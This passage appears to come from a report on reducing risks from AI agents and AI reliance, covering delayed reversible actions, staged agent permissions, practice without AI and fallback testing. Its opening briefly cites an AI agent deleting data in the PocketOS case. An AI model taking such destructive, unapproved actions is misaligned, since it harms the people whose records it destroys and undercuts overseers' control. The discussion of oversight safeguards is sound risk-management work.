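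The evidence for reversible actions comes mostly from case reports such as the PocketOS deletion. A delay like the one Railway now applies works even if nobody is watching when the agent acts, but someone still has to notice the mistake before the delay ends.

With staged permissions, an agent might first only read records, then draft changes for approval, and later make small changes alone. Many companies already limit how much agents do without a person. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It is hard to decide when to extend the permissions. After 1,000 independent actions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 errors a day for an agent taking a million actions a day. A good record on small changes may also be weak evidence of how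 the agent will handle larger ones.

The evidence for practising without AI is weaker. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work with the AI switched off and auditing performance separately with and without it. But the Polish doctors already did almost half their examinations without AI, so if AI caused their results to fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. For experienced staff, audits therefore seem more useful than a fixed quota of practice, because they would show whether there is a problem to fix. The case for unaided practice is stronger for beginners, since the short experiments suggest they learn less when AI supplies the answers.

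A fallback plan is hard to judge until someone tries it. Grigorev's daily restore test, which he introduced after losing his course platform, is a good model because it checks that the backup works. The insurer could similarly have one claims team work without AI for a day and count the claims it settles. If the team settles 15 when the plan assumes 25, the insurer can train or hire people before an outage.
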